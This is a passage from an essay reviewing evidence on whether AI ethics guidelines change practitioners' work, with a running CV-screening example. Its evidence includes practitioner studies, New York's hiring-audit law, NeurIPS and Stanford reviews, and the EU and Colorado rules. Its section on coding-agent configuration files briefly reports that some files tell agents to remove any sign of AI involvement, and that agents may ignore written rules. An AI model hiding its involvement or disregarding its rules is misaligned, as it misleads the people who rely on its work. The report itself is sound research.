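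The short paper reports the direction of each effect but not its size. The engineers also worked alone on an assignment, without a launch date or a product manager, and the researchers caution that the findings may be specific to this setting. Even so, the experiment is a better guide than the ACM study to how AI practitioners respond to advice on bias, because it measured the programs they wrote.

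Two smaller studies suggest that documents can at least affect what practitioners notice and design. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd found that machine learning engineers noticed ethical problems in a dataset more readily when it came with a datasheet, a standard document describing where the data came from and how it should be used. *AI ethics unwrapped* reports on workshops in which AI developers in Germany designed tools for hypothetical uses. Ethics strongly influenced their designs, and they added technical features to protect users and other people affected. But developers at an ethics workshop have time to think about ethics and know that the organisers are interested in it. To isolate the effect of a guideline, researchers would need similar developers to design the same tools without one.

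## Studies of AI practitioners at work

McNamara and colleagues could isolate the effect of a code of ethics partly because their participants had no managers or launch date. Other researchers have asked people who build AI for a living what they do about fairness, privacy and similar concerns at work. Without a control group, these researchers can seldom tell what caused a change, but they can find out whether practitioners think anything has changed.

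*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed papers, published up to August 2025, that contain evidence from practitioners in companies. Responsible AI is the industry's name for work meant to make AI systems fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computing and general databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Of the 161 papers, the earliest two are from 2019 and 49 are from 2024.

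The evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 people each, while 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three involved observing and questioning people as they worked, and only two reported a controlled experiment. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. They may also overstate how careful they are, or how little their employer helps.

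Most of the participants were in Western countries. The United States is the largest group by either of the two figures the review gives, 130 of the 161 papers in one place and 38% in another. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies are about systems that classify or predict, such as the CV-screening tool, and the reviewers call for research inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

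Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use they describe. All nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but were partly assessing their own work. They also report many problems, so the review doesn't read as promotional.

### Volunteers in 2019

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe the early period in detail in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, one of the 161 studies. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. The participants included engineers, lawyers, product managers and marketing staff, and all did some responsible AI work that directly affected products.

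Fourteen of the 26 practitioners worked on this alone rather than in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. Some had learned to use that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, which had published the COMPAS investigation, found out about the product. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

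Employers also had no good way to reward the work. They judged product teams on clicks, new users, lost customers and revenue, and volunteers struggled to fit what they had done into performance reviews. At the company with the CV tool, a data scientist who spent a week testing how the model treats career gaps might have no figure to show at the end of the year, unlike a colleague who made the ranking slightly more accurate. One data scientist who volunteered described seeing ethical concerns that more senior people had the power to decide on. A few participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

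A few employers were doing better, with internal review boards, product reviews before release, or responsibility shared among several teams. But Rakova and colleagues recruited through contacts and recommendations and chose only people who already did this work, so companies in general were probably doing less than the 19 in the study.

They also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how a typical AI company could improve. Several groups thought the company should first ask whether an AI system was appropriate, and should give employees, committees and board members the power to stop it. So at least some practitioners wanted the option of not building a system, which Greene, Hoffmann and Stark could not find in published principles.

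### From individual initiative to routine

The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe more organized fairness testing after about 2023. In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for it usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident, and some discovered biases "by happenstance". In the later studies, more companies have their own testing procedures and dedicated staff to run them. Some teams now look for likely bias while still deciding what problem the system should solve.

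The use of toolkits and documentation changed in the same way. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of tools such as Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 until a researcher showed them. More recent participants use these tools to check products and adapt them to their own systems. Some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which begins to solve the problem with incentives that Rakova and colleagues described.

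*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist that researchers designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers asked how the practitioners currently dealt with unfairness, what they wanted or feared from a checklist, and how their companies might use one. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised habits into a regular process and give individual advocates more influence. For example, an advocate who wants to delay a launch has a stronger case if the team hasn't completed an official fairness test. But the researchers also warned that practitioners may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs.

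The second study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), started from the premise that general-purpose checklists can be too unspecific to use. Deng and colleagues report that the participating data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items and built them into their existing work, whereas few practitioners in 2020 had used a checklist day to day. But the 2024 study examined how practitioners might adapt a checklist, so it is better evidence that they can do so than that most of them do.

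Comparing early and late studies can mislead if the later researchers recruited people who knew more. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, partly avoids this problem by interviewing some of the same AI developers twice. Vaast conducted 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023, and Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part in both rounds. These 26 thought their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, regardless of their own experience with responsible AI.

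Their answers are harder to explain by a change in the sample. But ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and made AI a constant topic of public discussion, which could have had this effect even without any new guidelines since 2020.

### How a check becomes a formality

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 report the complaint that policies, guidelines and tools are too abstract for the work at hand. These counts have the same weakness as the surveys of guidelines, because a paper counts equally whether the complaint is its main finding or a remark by one participant. But the complaints appear from 2019 through 2025, including in studies of companies that had created official roles and procedures.

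A procedure can lose its value without anyone intending it. The steps that practitioners describe are roughly these:

1. Managers hire first for product and model development, so few people are available for fairness tests, user research or policy.
2. The product team sets the budget and the launch date, and any evaluation has to fit into what remains.
3. The evaluators carry out a superficial test, because a deeper one would delay the launch and managers resist delays.
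4. They complete the documentation anyway, since the procedure requires it.
5. People who wanted to do the work properly become discouraged. Some burn out, and others choose projects with more resources.

The team still completes the document because it takes the least time. Writing that the team has assessed bias might take an afternoon, but finding out whether the CV tool marks down older women or people who have cared for a relative might take several weeks. With two days left before launch, the team could compare the selection rates of men and women, truthfully answer the European questionnaire's question about metrics, and leave the rest undone.

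Practitioners in several studies feared that their own ethics procedures were becoming box-ticking exercises. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, in which organizations adopt formal procedures without changing their daily work. The people closest to the paperwork often object to it. Start-ups find it even harder to put guidelines into practice, since many are trying to survive and have no dedicated ethics staff.

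*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) adds that practitioners may not use tools as intended, or at all, if the tools don't fit their work routines and their employers' incentives. For a doctoral thesis, Rattay followed one team over a longer period as it tried to fit ethics toolkits into technical work. Rattay describes the effect on the developers as moral stress, a term from psychology and nursing research. Giving developers more moral tasks without more time or authority may increase their stress more than it improves the product.

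Senior managers also complain that the guidance is abstract. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, the economist Jacques Bughin found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology firms. Deng and colleagues attribute this difficulty largely to a poor match between the guidelines and the stages of building a system. A principle such as "be fair" applies to collecting data, choosing a target, training and monitoring, but each stage requires a different decision.

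### Practitioners who misuse fairness metrics

Making guidance more specific doesn't help practitioners who can't interpret it. More than 120 of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lack some of the expertise they need, even when responsible AI is their job. In several interview studies, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand how the metrics differed.

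Some participants in a 2022 study made the common mistake of deleting a sensitive feature, such as sex, and assuming that this removed the bias. Bias can remain because other features may be correlated with the deleted one, just as other details in a CV can indicate an applicant's sex after the name is removed. Deleting the feature also makes the remaining bias harder to detect.

Agathe Balayn and other researchers described a different mistake in 2023. Many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked. This method is unreliable because, as Chouldechova's proof implies, a model that fails some metrics may well pass others.

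In the worked example with groups A and B, a team could include the tool's equal error rates in its file and omit the unequal selection rates. Every figure in the file would be correct, and the head of product would have no reason to ask for more.

Numbers may also carry more authority than they deserve. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), David Gray Widder interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, about what counts as legitimate work on AI ethics. He found that practices gained some legitimacy by drawing on automation and quantification, which supports part of Hagendorff's argument about measurable values. If a recruiter objects that the tool misunderstands carers' CVs and a colleague answers with a table of metrics, the colleague may win the argument even if nobody in the room can explain the table.

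### Whether guidelines caused the improvement

Some practitioners in these studies directly credit guidelines with influencing their work. Designers and product teams told researchers that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical guide to designing AI products, had alerted them to overlooked risks for customers. Australian practitioners traced some of their awareness to their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Others had built NIST's voluntary risk framework into their companies' procedures. In the United States and Britain, many first learned about responsible AI when their employer introduced a policy or when it became a subject of public discussion.

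This evidence is enough to reject the claim that guidelines change nothing. It is weaker evidence of how much they change, because people can misjudge what influenced them, and because scandals, new laws, customers' demands and published principles all came in the same few years.

The main surveys of guidelines found that fairness appears in them at least as often as privacy. Yet in the interview studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and privacy was the main concern they raised, largely because of the GDPR and a Californian privacy law. If guidelines were the main influence on practitioners, one would expect these early interviewees to know about both. Privacy also came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two.

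Privacy law tells companies what to do with data, which made its relevance to software much more obvious than that of discrimination law. Legal backing can't explain the difference between the two principles, because discrimination was illegal too.

In one of the four surveys, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2022, AI practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while a representative sample of Americans leaned towards safety and privacy. The guidelines' emphasis on fairness may therefore reflect the views of people who work on AI more than those of the public.

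Practitioners also use the law to get money and staff. A manager who sees fairness testing as optional may refuse to pay for it, but will find it harder to refuse if the company can't sell its product in Europe without it. Large companies have legal and compliance departments with budgets and influence, and an advocate who presents neglecting the work as a legal risk can draw on their support. Deng and colleagues note that this can happen before a law takes effect, and that several companies wrote policies, hired specialists and set up internal reviews because they expected regulation.

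Advocates also appeal to profit. Explainability gained support in some companies once customers asked for it, and many practitioners tell managers that preventing harm protects the company's reputation. But some companies then do only the work that is good for publicity.

Legal pressure can also lead to compliance that is only formal. In studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, companies often required fairness testing formally but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with Edelman's findings on how American employers responded to civil rights law.

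The improvements reported in the review are mostly in awareness, job titles, procedures and tools. These change what practitioners do, so the critics' claim is too strong as a statement about working habits. Interviews with developers can't show whether applicants get fairer treatment as a result.

### Rules written for coding agents

*Ethics by Configuration* looks at what programmers wrote for their own use, which avoids some of the problems with interviews. In August 2026, the researchers collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public software projects. They had two language models compare each part of a file with Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, and checked samples of the results by hand. They found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of the files, and 61.5% of the projects had at least one such file.

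Accountability appeared in 20.6% of the files, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%. Fairness appeared in only 5.6%, and the well-being of people, society and the environment in 0.6%.

The researchers then read a sample of files for each principle. The instructions in the 93 fairness files were to make the software work in other languages, make it usable by people with disabilities, or write for non-experts. None of the files dealt with discrimination or bias. If the sample is representative, files that do are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of the fairness files.

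This is less alarming than it sounds, because most software doesn't make decisions about people. A project that displays maps has users who need translations, but it doesn't screen applicants. The sample also includes only public projects, and a company would probably keep the code for its hiring tool private. Even so, the same word has again come to mean a narrower set of tasks that are easier to check, such as giving a button a Spanish label.

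The rules on accountability have a similar limit. Of 95 files in that sample, 57 required a person to approve an action before the agent took it, but only 15 required a person to review the result. Someone working fast can approve an action with one click and never find out whether the code was any good. Some rules on transparency contradicted others. Of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, six told the agent to remove any sign of AI involvement.

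These files contain hundreds of concrete instructions that correspond to a principle, which is evidence against the charge that principles are always too abstract to use. But guidelines may not have inspired these instructions. Programmers kept passwords out of shared code long before anyone published AI principles, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the instructions may just be good engineering.

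It is also not known whether the agents follow the rules. Nearly all the rules are ordinary sentences, which an agent can ignore. Projects can also use settings and small scripts that block an action, but these and similar technical files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content. The researchers recommend combining written rules with these technical controls, for example by adding a script that scans for passwords before the agent saves its changes.

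### Disagreement among people who share a cause

Most explanations of why companies ignore their principles involve commercial pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied a field where many people have a strong moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers, investigators and charity workers.

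They object to the idea of a gap between principles and practice because it implies that people start with a clear principle and then fail to follow it. In their account, people work out what a principle means while making technical decisions, and their profession and employer influence what they notice.

Privacy is their clearest example. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed that an abuser might be watching the user's screen, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another participant, an investigator who works with data from the dark web, understood privacy as a duty to protect data already collected, and thought it should not hinder the search for victims. Both could tell an assessor that they take privacy seriously,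 even though the chatbot makes people hard to trace and the investigator's work depends on tracing them.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator had little to say when asked whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling | Include affected people and other professions when defining the problem |
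| Another aim outweighs it | A specialist in business software put revenue ahead of social aims | Record who made the trade-off and why |
| Nobody acts on it | A researcher wanted to work alongside future users but lacked the money, contacts and authority | Provide resources and make responsibilities clear |
| The finished system does not preserve it | Organisations abandoned tools after staff left | Plan and pay for maintenance |

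The first three resemble James Rest's account of how people can fail to act morally, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel look for the causes more in institutions and professions than in individual character. Stricter checks would therefore not be enough. A check can catch a team that ignores its own definition of privacy, but it will miss a team whose definition leaves out the people most at risk.

The study can't establish how common each problem is. The researchers chose 14 people for their variety, relied on their accounts and did not speak to survivors of trafficking. The first row of the table rests on one person's brief answer to one question, which could have reflected tiredness or caution. The third row describes the same shortage of time, money and authority that Rakova and colleagues had found in 2019. So some of what Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe is an ordinary failure to put principles into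 practice. Their interviews add other causes to that explanation.

Their remedies also depend on more documentation, which a hurried team could turn into another formality. But they have good reason to want it, since a finished tool may not show the ethical decisions behind it. One team developing a screening tool for workers who might be exploited considered collecting photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Staff who worked directly with these workers supported the idea, but the developers decided that the photographs could put the workers in danger and left them out. Somebody inspecting the finished tool would see no sign of that discussion. A member of the team said they could work so carefully because a research institute gave them the "luxury of time".

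## Procedures that are compulsory

ALTAI and most company checklists are voluntary, so a team that skips one risks little. But some governments, conferences and funders have made similar procedures compulsory, and researchers have studied a few of the results. If guidelines fail mainly because nobody enforces them, these compulsory procedures should change practice more than voluntary ones do.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

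New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools much like the one in the CV example. The city passed it in 2021 and, after two delays, began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion has three duties:

- hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell applicants in the city that it uses the tool

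The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the worked example, group B's ratio is 0.53, which is below the 0.8 rule of thumb. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.53, keep using the tool and comply fully with the law, although it might lose a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

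The audit required by the New York law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not test for age discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

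- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other factor
- uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

The law does not cover a recruiter who describes the software's ranking of applicants as one of several equally important factors, even if she rarely reads past the top ten names. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. A rejected applicant has no formal way to dispute an employer's decision that the law does not apply.

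*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

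Some of the 95% may not have broken the law, because they did not use such a tool or used one in a way that the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

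The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues explain that an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to withhold the audit. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.53 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

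### Later audits and the state's review

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audit reports. They found 44 published by November 2024, containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published a report.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Still, some employers do publish unfavourable results.

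The audits have other weaknesses, many of which the law allows:

- An employer can rely on data pooled from several companies, and may contribute little or none of it.
- Where there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people.
- Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.
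- In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation.

Missing data could change many of the results, so a published ratio of 0.9 is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it appears. Gerchick and colleagues calculated a worst case for each group by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. In that case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share fell to 28%.

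Employers also did not reliably repeat the audit. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools and so no longer needed an audit. Some of the new reports, however, appeared to reuse data from the previous year's period.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement, and the New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's report of December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

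The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, reports two in two years. When state auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

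Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that a tool assessed them. They normally learn this from a notice, and employers that have decided the law does not apply to them do not send one.

Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited a lack of resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it benefits if employers worry about enforcement.

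Local Law 144 is therefore a test of a compulsory procedure with little enforcement, and it did have some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Others had to measure their tools for the first time, which may have started useful discussions. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the published audits are too few, too selective and too hard to compare from year to year.

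### Impact statements at a research conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, required authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact, covering good and bad consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) describes the official guidance as limited. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose papers were theoretical could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. Authors were unsure how anyone would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow. The organisers had told them that they would not reject any paper because of its statement alone.

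The requirement produced a great deal of text. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compiled a dataset covering all 1,898 papers at the conference, and Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements closely. The statements discussed privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. They varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded.

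A compulsory question can make researchers write about harms other than bias. But they usually wrote their statements after finishing the experiments, when the paper was nearly due. By then, someone who had trained a model on a questionable dataset could describe the problem more easily than fix it. A collection of statements also cannot show whether writing one led anyone to choose a different project the next year.

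The conference introduced a separate ethics review at the same time, and this had more visible effects. The programme chairs reported that 13 papers, out of more than 9,000 submissions, went to specialist ethics reviewers. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some of those authors had to rewrite their impact statement, and others had to change the work itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset. The review affected very few papers, but it led to actual changes, and the reviewers' advice could stop a paper from being accepted.

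In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable to each item. One item is whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society, and others cover matters such as code and statistical errors. The organisers later began rejecting papers that lacked the checklist, but authors could still answer no and give a reason. The organisers therefore enforce completion of the form much more strictly than any particular answer. There seems to be no study of whether authors thought harder about harm under the statement or the checklist.

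### Research money that depends on a review

Stanford University tried an earlier and stricter check, the Ethics and Society Review, which its founders attached to a grant programme for AI research. *ESR* (2021), a paper by those founders, explains that researchers often need money, while most AI research at the university does not need approval from an institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in experiments. The new review instead considers risks to society, such as those from a surveillance tool that works exactly as intended.

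The process has four steps:

1. The grant programme judges the proposals on their merits and passes on those it wants to fund.
2. The researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them.
3. A panel of academics from different disciplines responds, and may ask for further changes.
4. The programme releases the money once the process is complete.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a later survey, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%, which implies only about 26 answers. The researchers were also judging their own projects, in a survey run by the people who had created the review. There was no comparison group, so some researchers might have made the same changes after talking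 to a colleague.

Even so, more than half reported a change in the research itself, which requires more than completing a form. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the involvement of different groups in the research, harmful uses of the results, and representation in the data. Fairness was prominent here too, although nobody had given the panel a fairness metric to check.

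Ordinary grant applications give researchers less reason to be candid about risks than Stanford's programme did. Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders such as the US National Science Foundation also ask how research will affect society, but mostly about the benefits. An applicant who volunteers a serious risk may lose the grant to one who doesn't. At Stanford, everyone had to discuss risks, and only after the programme had decided that it wanted to fund their work.

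### The European Union's postponed duty

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty than New York's law. Developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or otherwise harm people's rights, health or safety. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The company in the example would have to do this before selling its CV tool, while it could still change the data or the model.

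The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants would also find it hard to claim that the law did not apply. A developer can argue that a system on the high-risk list performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as this kind of tool does. For a large company, the fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty has two gaps similar to ALTAI's. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, and the developer of a recruitment tool normally assesses its own compliance. Regulators can inspect the documents and the system later.

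None of this has been tested, because the EU postponed the duties for recruitment tools, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of another product. The stated reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before enforcement begins.

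Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes testing for bias easier, because the tests often need information that data protection law restricts, such as applicants' ethnic origin.

### Colorado's repealed duty

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than the EU's rules, but the state replaced it before its duties took effect. The Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using high-risk systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The state first postponed the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued,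 according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, but a company does not have to show in advance that it has tried to avoid it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law also drops the annual impact assessments.

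Duties to inform people and keep records take their place. From 1 January 2027, an employer that rejects someone with the help of the CV tool will have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant will be able to correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires that this reviewer be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, have enough information to understand the tool's output, and not simply defer to it. But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that is open to dispute.

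This law is harder to avoid than New York's. It applies if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It would cover a recruiter who treats the ranking as one factor among several.

The developer must also disclose the tool's known limitations and risks. A developer that has never compared the tool's results for men and women has no known difference to disclose, so this duty, like New York's, gives companies a reason not to examine their tools too closely.

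The state attorney general will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give companies 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). In early December 2026, the law was still due to start in January, although Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

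Colorado has thus dropped a duty about fairness and given people a way to contest decisions, the reverse of the emphasis in company guidelines.

### Which features go with change

The cases differ in who decides whether the procedure applies, who reads the result, what happens on failure, and when the procedure takes place.

| Procedure | Who decides whether it applies | Who reads the result | What happens on failure | Timing |
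|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Mostly the employer | Anyone who finds it online; the city, occasionally | Fine for a missing audit, none for a low ratio | After design, then yearly |
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | The conference | Peer reviewers and readers | No rejection for the statement alone | After the research |
| Stanford review | The grant programme | A panel that replies | No money until the process is complete | Before the funded research |
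| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The developer, within narrow limits | The developer; regulators on inspection | Large fine or removal from the market | During design, before sale |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | The company, under a broad definition | The rejected applicant; the attorney general on investigation | Penalty, usually after a chance to correct | Notice before use; explanation and review after a decision |

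The Stanford review has the best evidence of changes to the work itself. It applied to every proposal the programme wanted to fund, and reviewers replied to what the researchers wrote. It also took place before the money was released, when researchers could still change their plans easily. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also obtained changes, even though the research was finished, because the conference could reject a paper. Few audits appeared in New York, where employers could decide that the law did not cover them and officials seldom checked.

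This pattern is plausible, but the comparison is weak. Only three of the five procedures have results, and researchers measured something different each time: published audits in New York, written text at NeurIPS, and opinions at Stanford. The Stanford review also differs from Local Law 144 in all four features, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Academics discussing a grant with colleagues may also be easier to influence than a company with a product to sell.

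Pollution control provides better evidence on one feature. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and others in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

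The experiment shows that compulsory audits can change conduct when the auditor does not depend on the company it audits. However, it tested several reforms together, and Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, whereas New York has none for impact ratios.

Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators put accountability for substance above compliance with procedure. New York, for example, could set a minimum impact ratio. But if employers could still decide whether the law applied to them, a minimum would give those with the worst tools another reason to say that it didn't. The city would probably have to limit that discretion first, or check a random sample of employers, including those that hadn't published an audit.

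## Training judgement instead of checking rules

A team can complete a checklist and still release a CV-screening tool that marks down carers for career gaps, if the list does not mention such gaps. Some critics of compliance would therefore rather train the people who build AI to notice such problems. The philosophical basis of this integrity-based approach is virtue ethics, which in Europe goes back to Aristotle. Virtue ethics starts from what makes a good person rather than rules that everyone must follow. A virtue such as honesty is a settled tendency to see what matters in a situation and respond well, and people acquire it mainly through practice.

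Ryan Khurana made an early case for applying this approach to AI in *Virtues Not Principles* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020). Khurana argues that companies either ignore principles or bend them to fit what they already do. Regulators can punish bad behaviour, but Khurana thinks penalties don't make anyone look for harms that no rule mentions.

### Hagendorff's six virtues

In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) developed the idea into a framework. He began with the principles that recur in guidelines, according to his own survey and those by Jobin and colleagues and Fjeld and colleagues. For each principle, he asked which character trait would lead practitioners to satisfy it of their own accord. A just person, for example, would want to avoid discriminatory results even if no guideline required it. Grouping the principles by trait gave him four basic virtues, which the last column of the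 table applies to the CV tool.

| Virtue | Principles it covers | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, inclusion, diversity | Test whether the tool marks down carers |
| Honesty | Transparency, explainability, admitting mistakes | Tell customers that nobody has tested the tool on older applicants |
| Responsibility | Accountability, legality, accuracy, long-term consequences | Keep checking results after release instead of leaving this to the recruiter |
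| Care | Safety, privacy, well-being, sustainability, hidden costs | Find out how much the data labellers earn |

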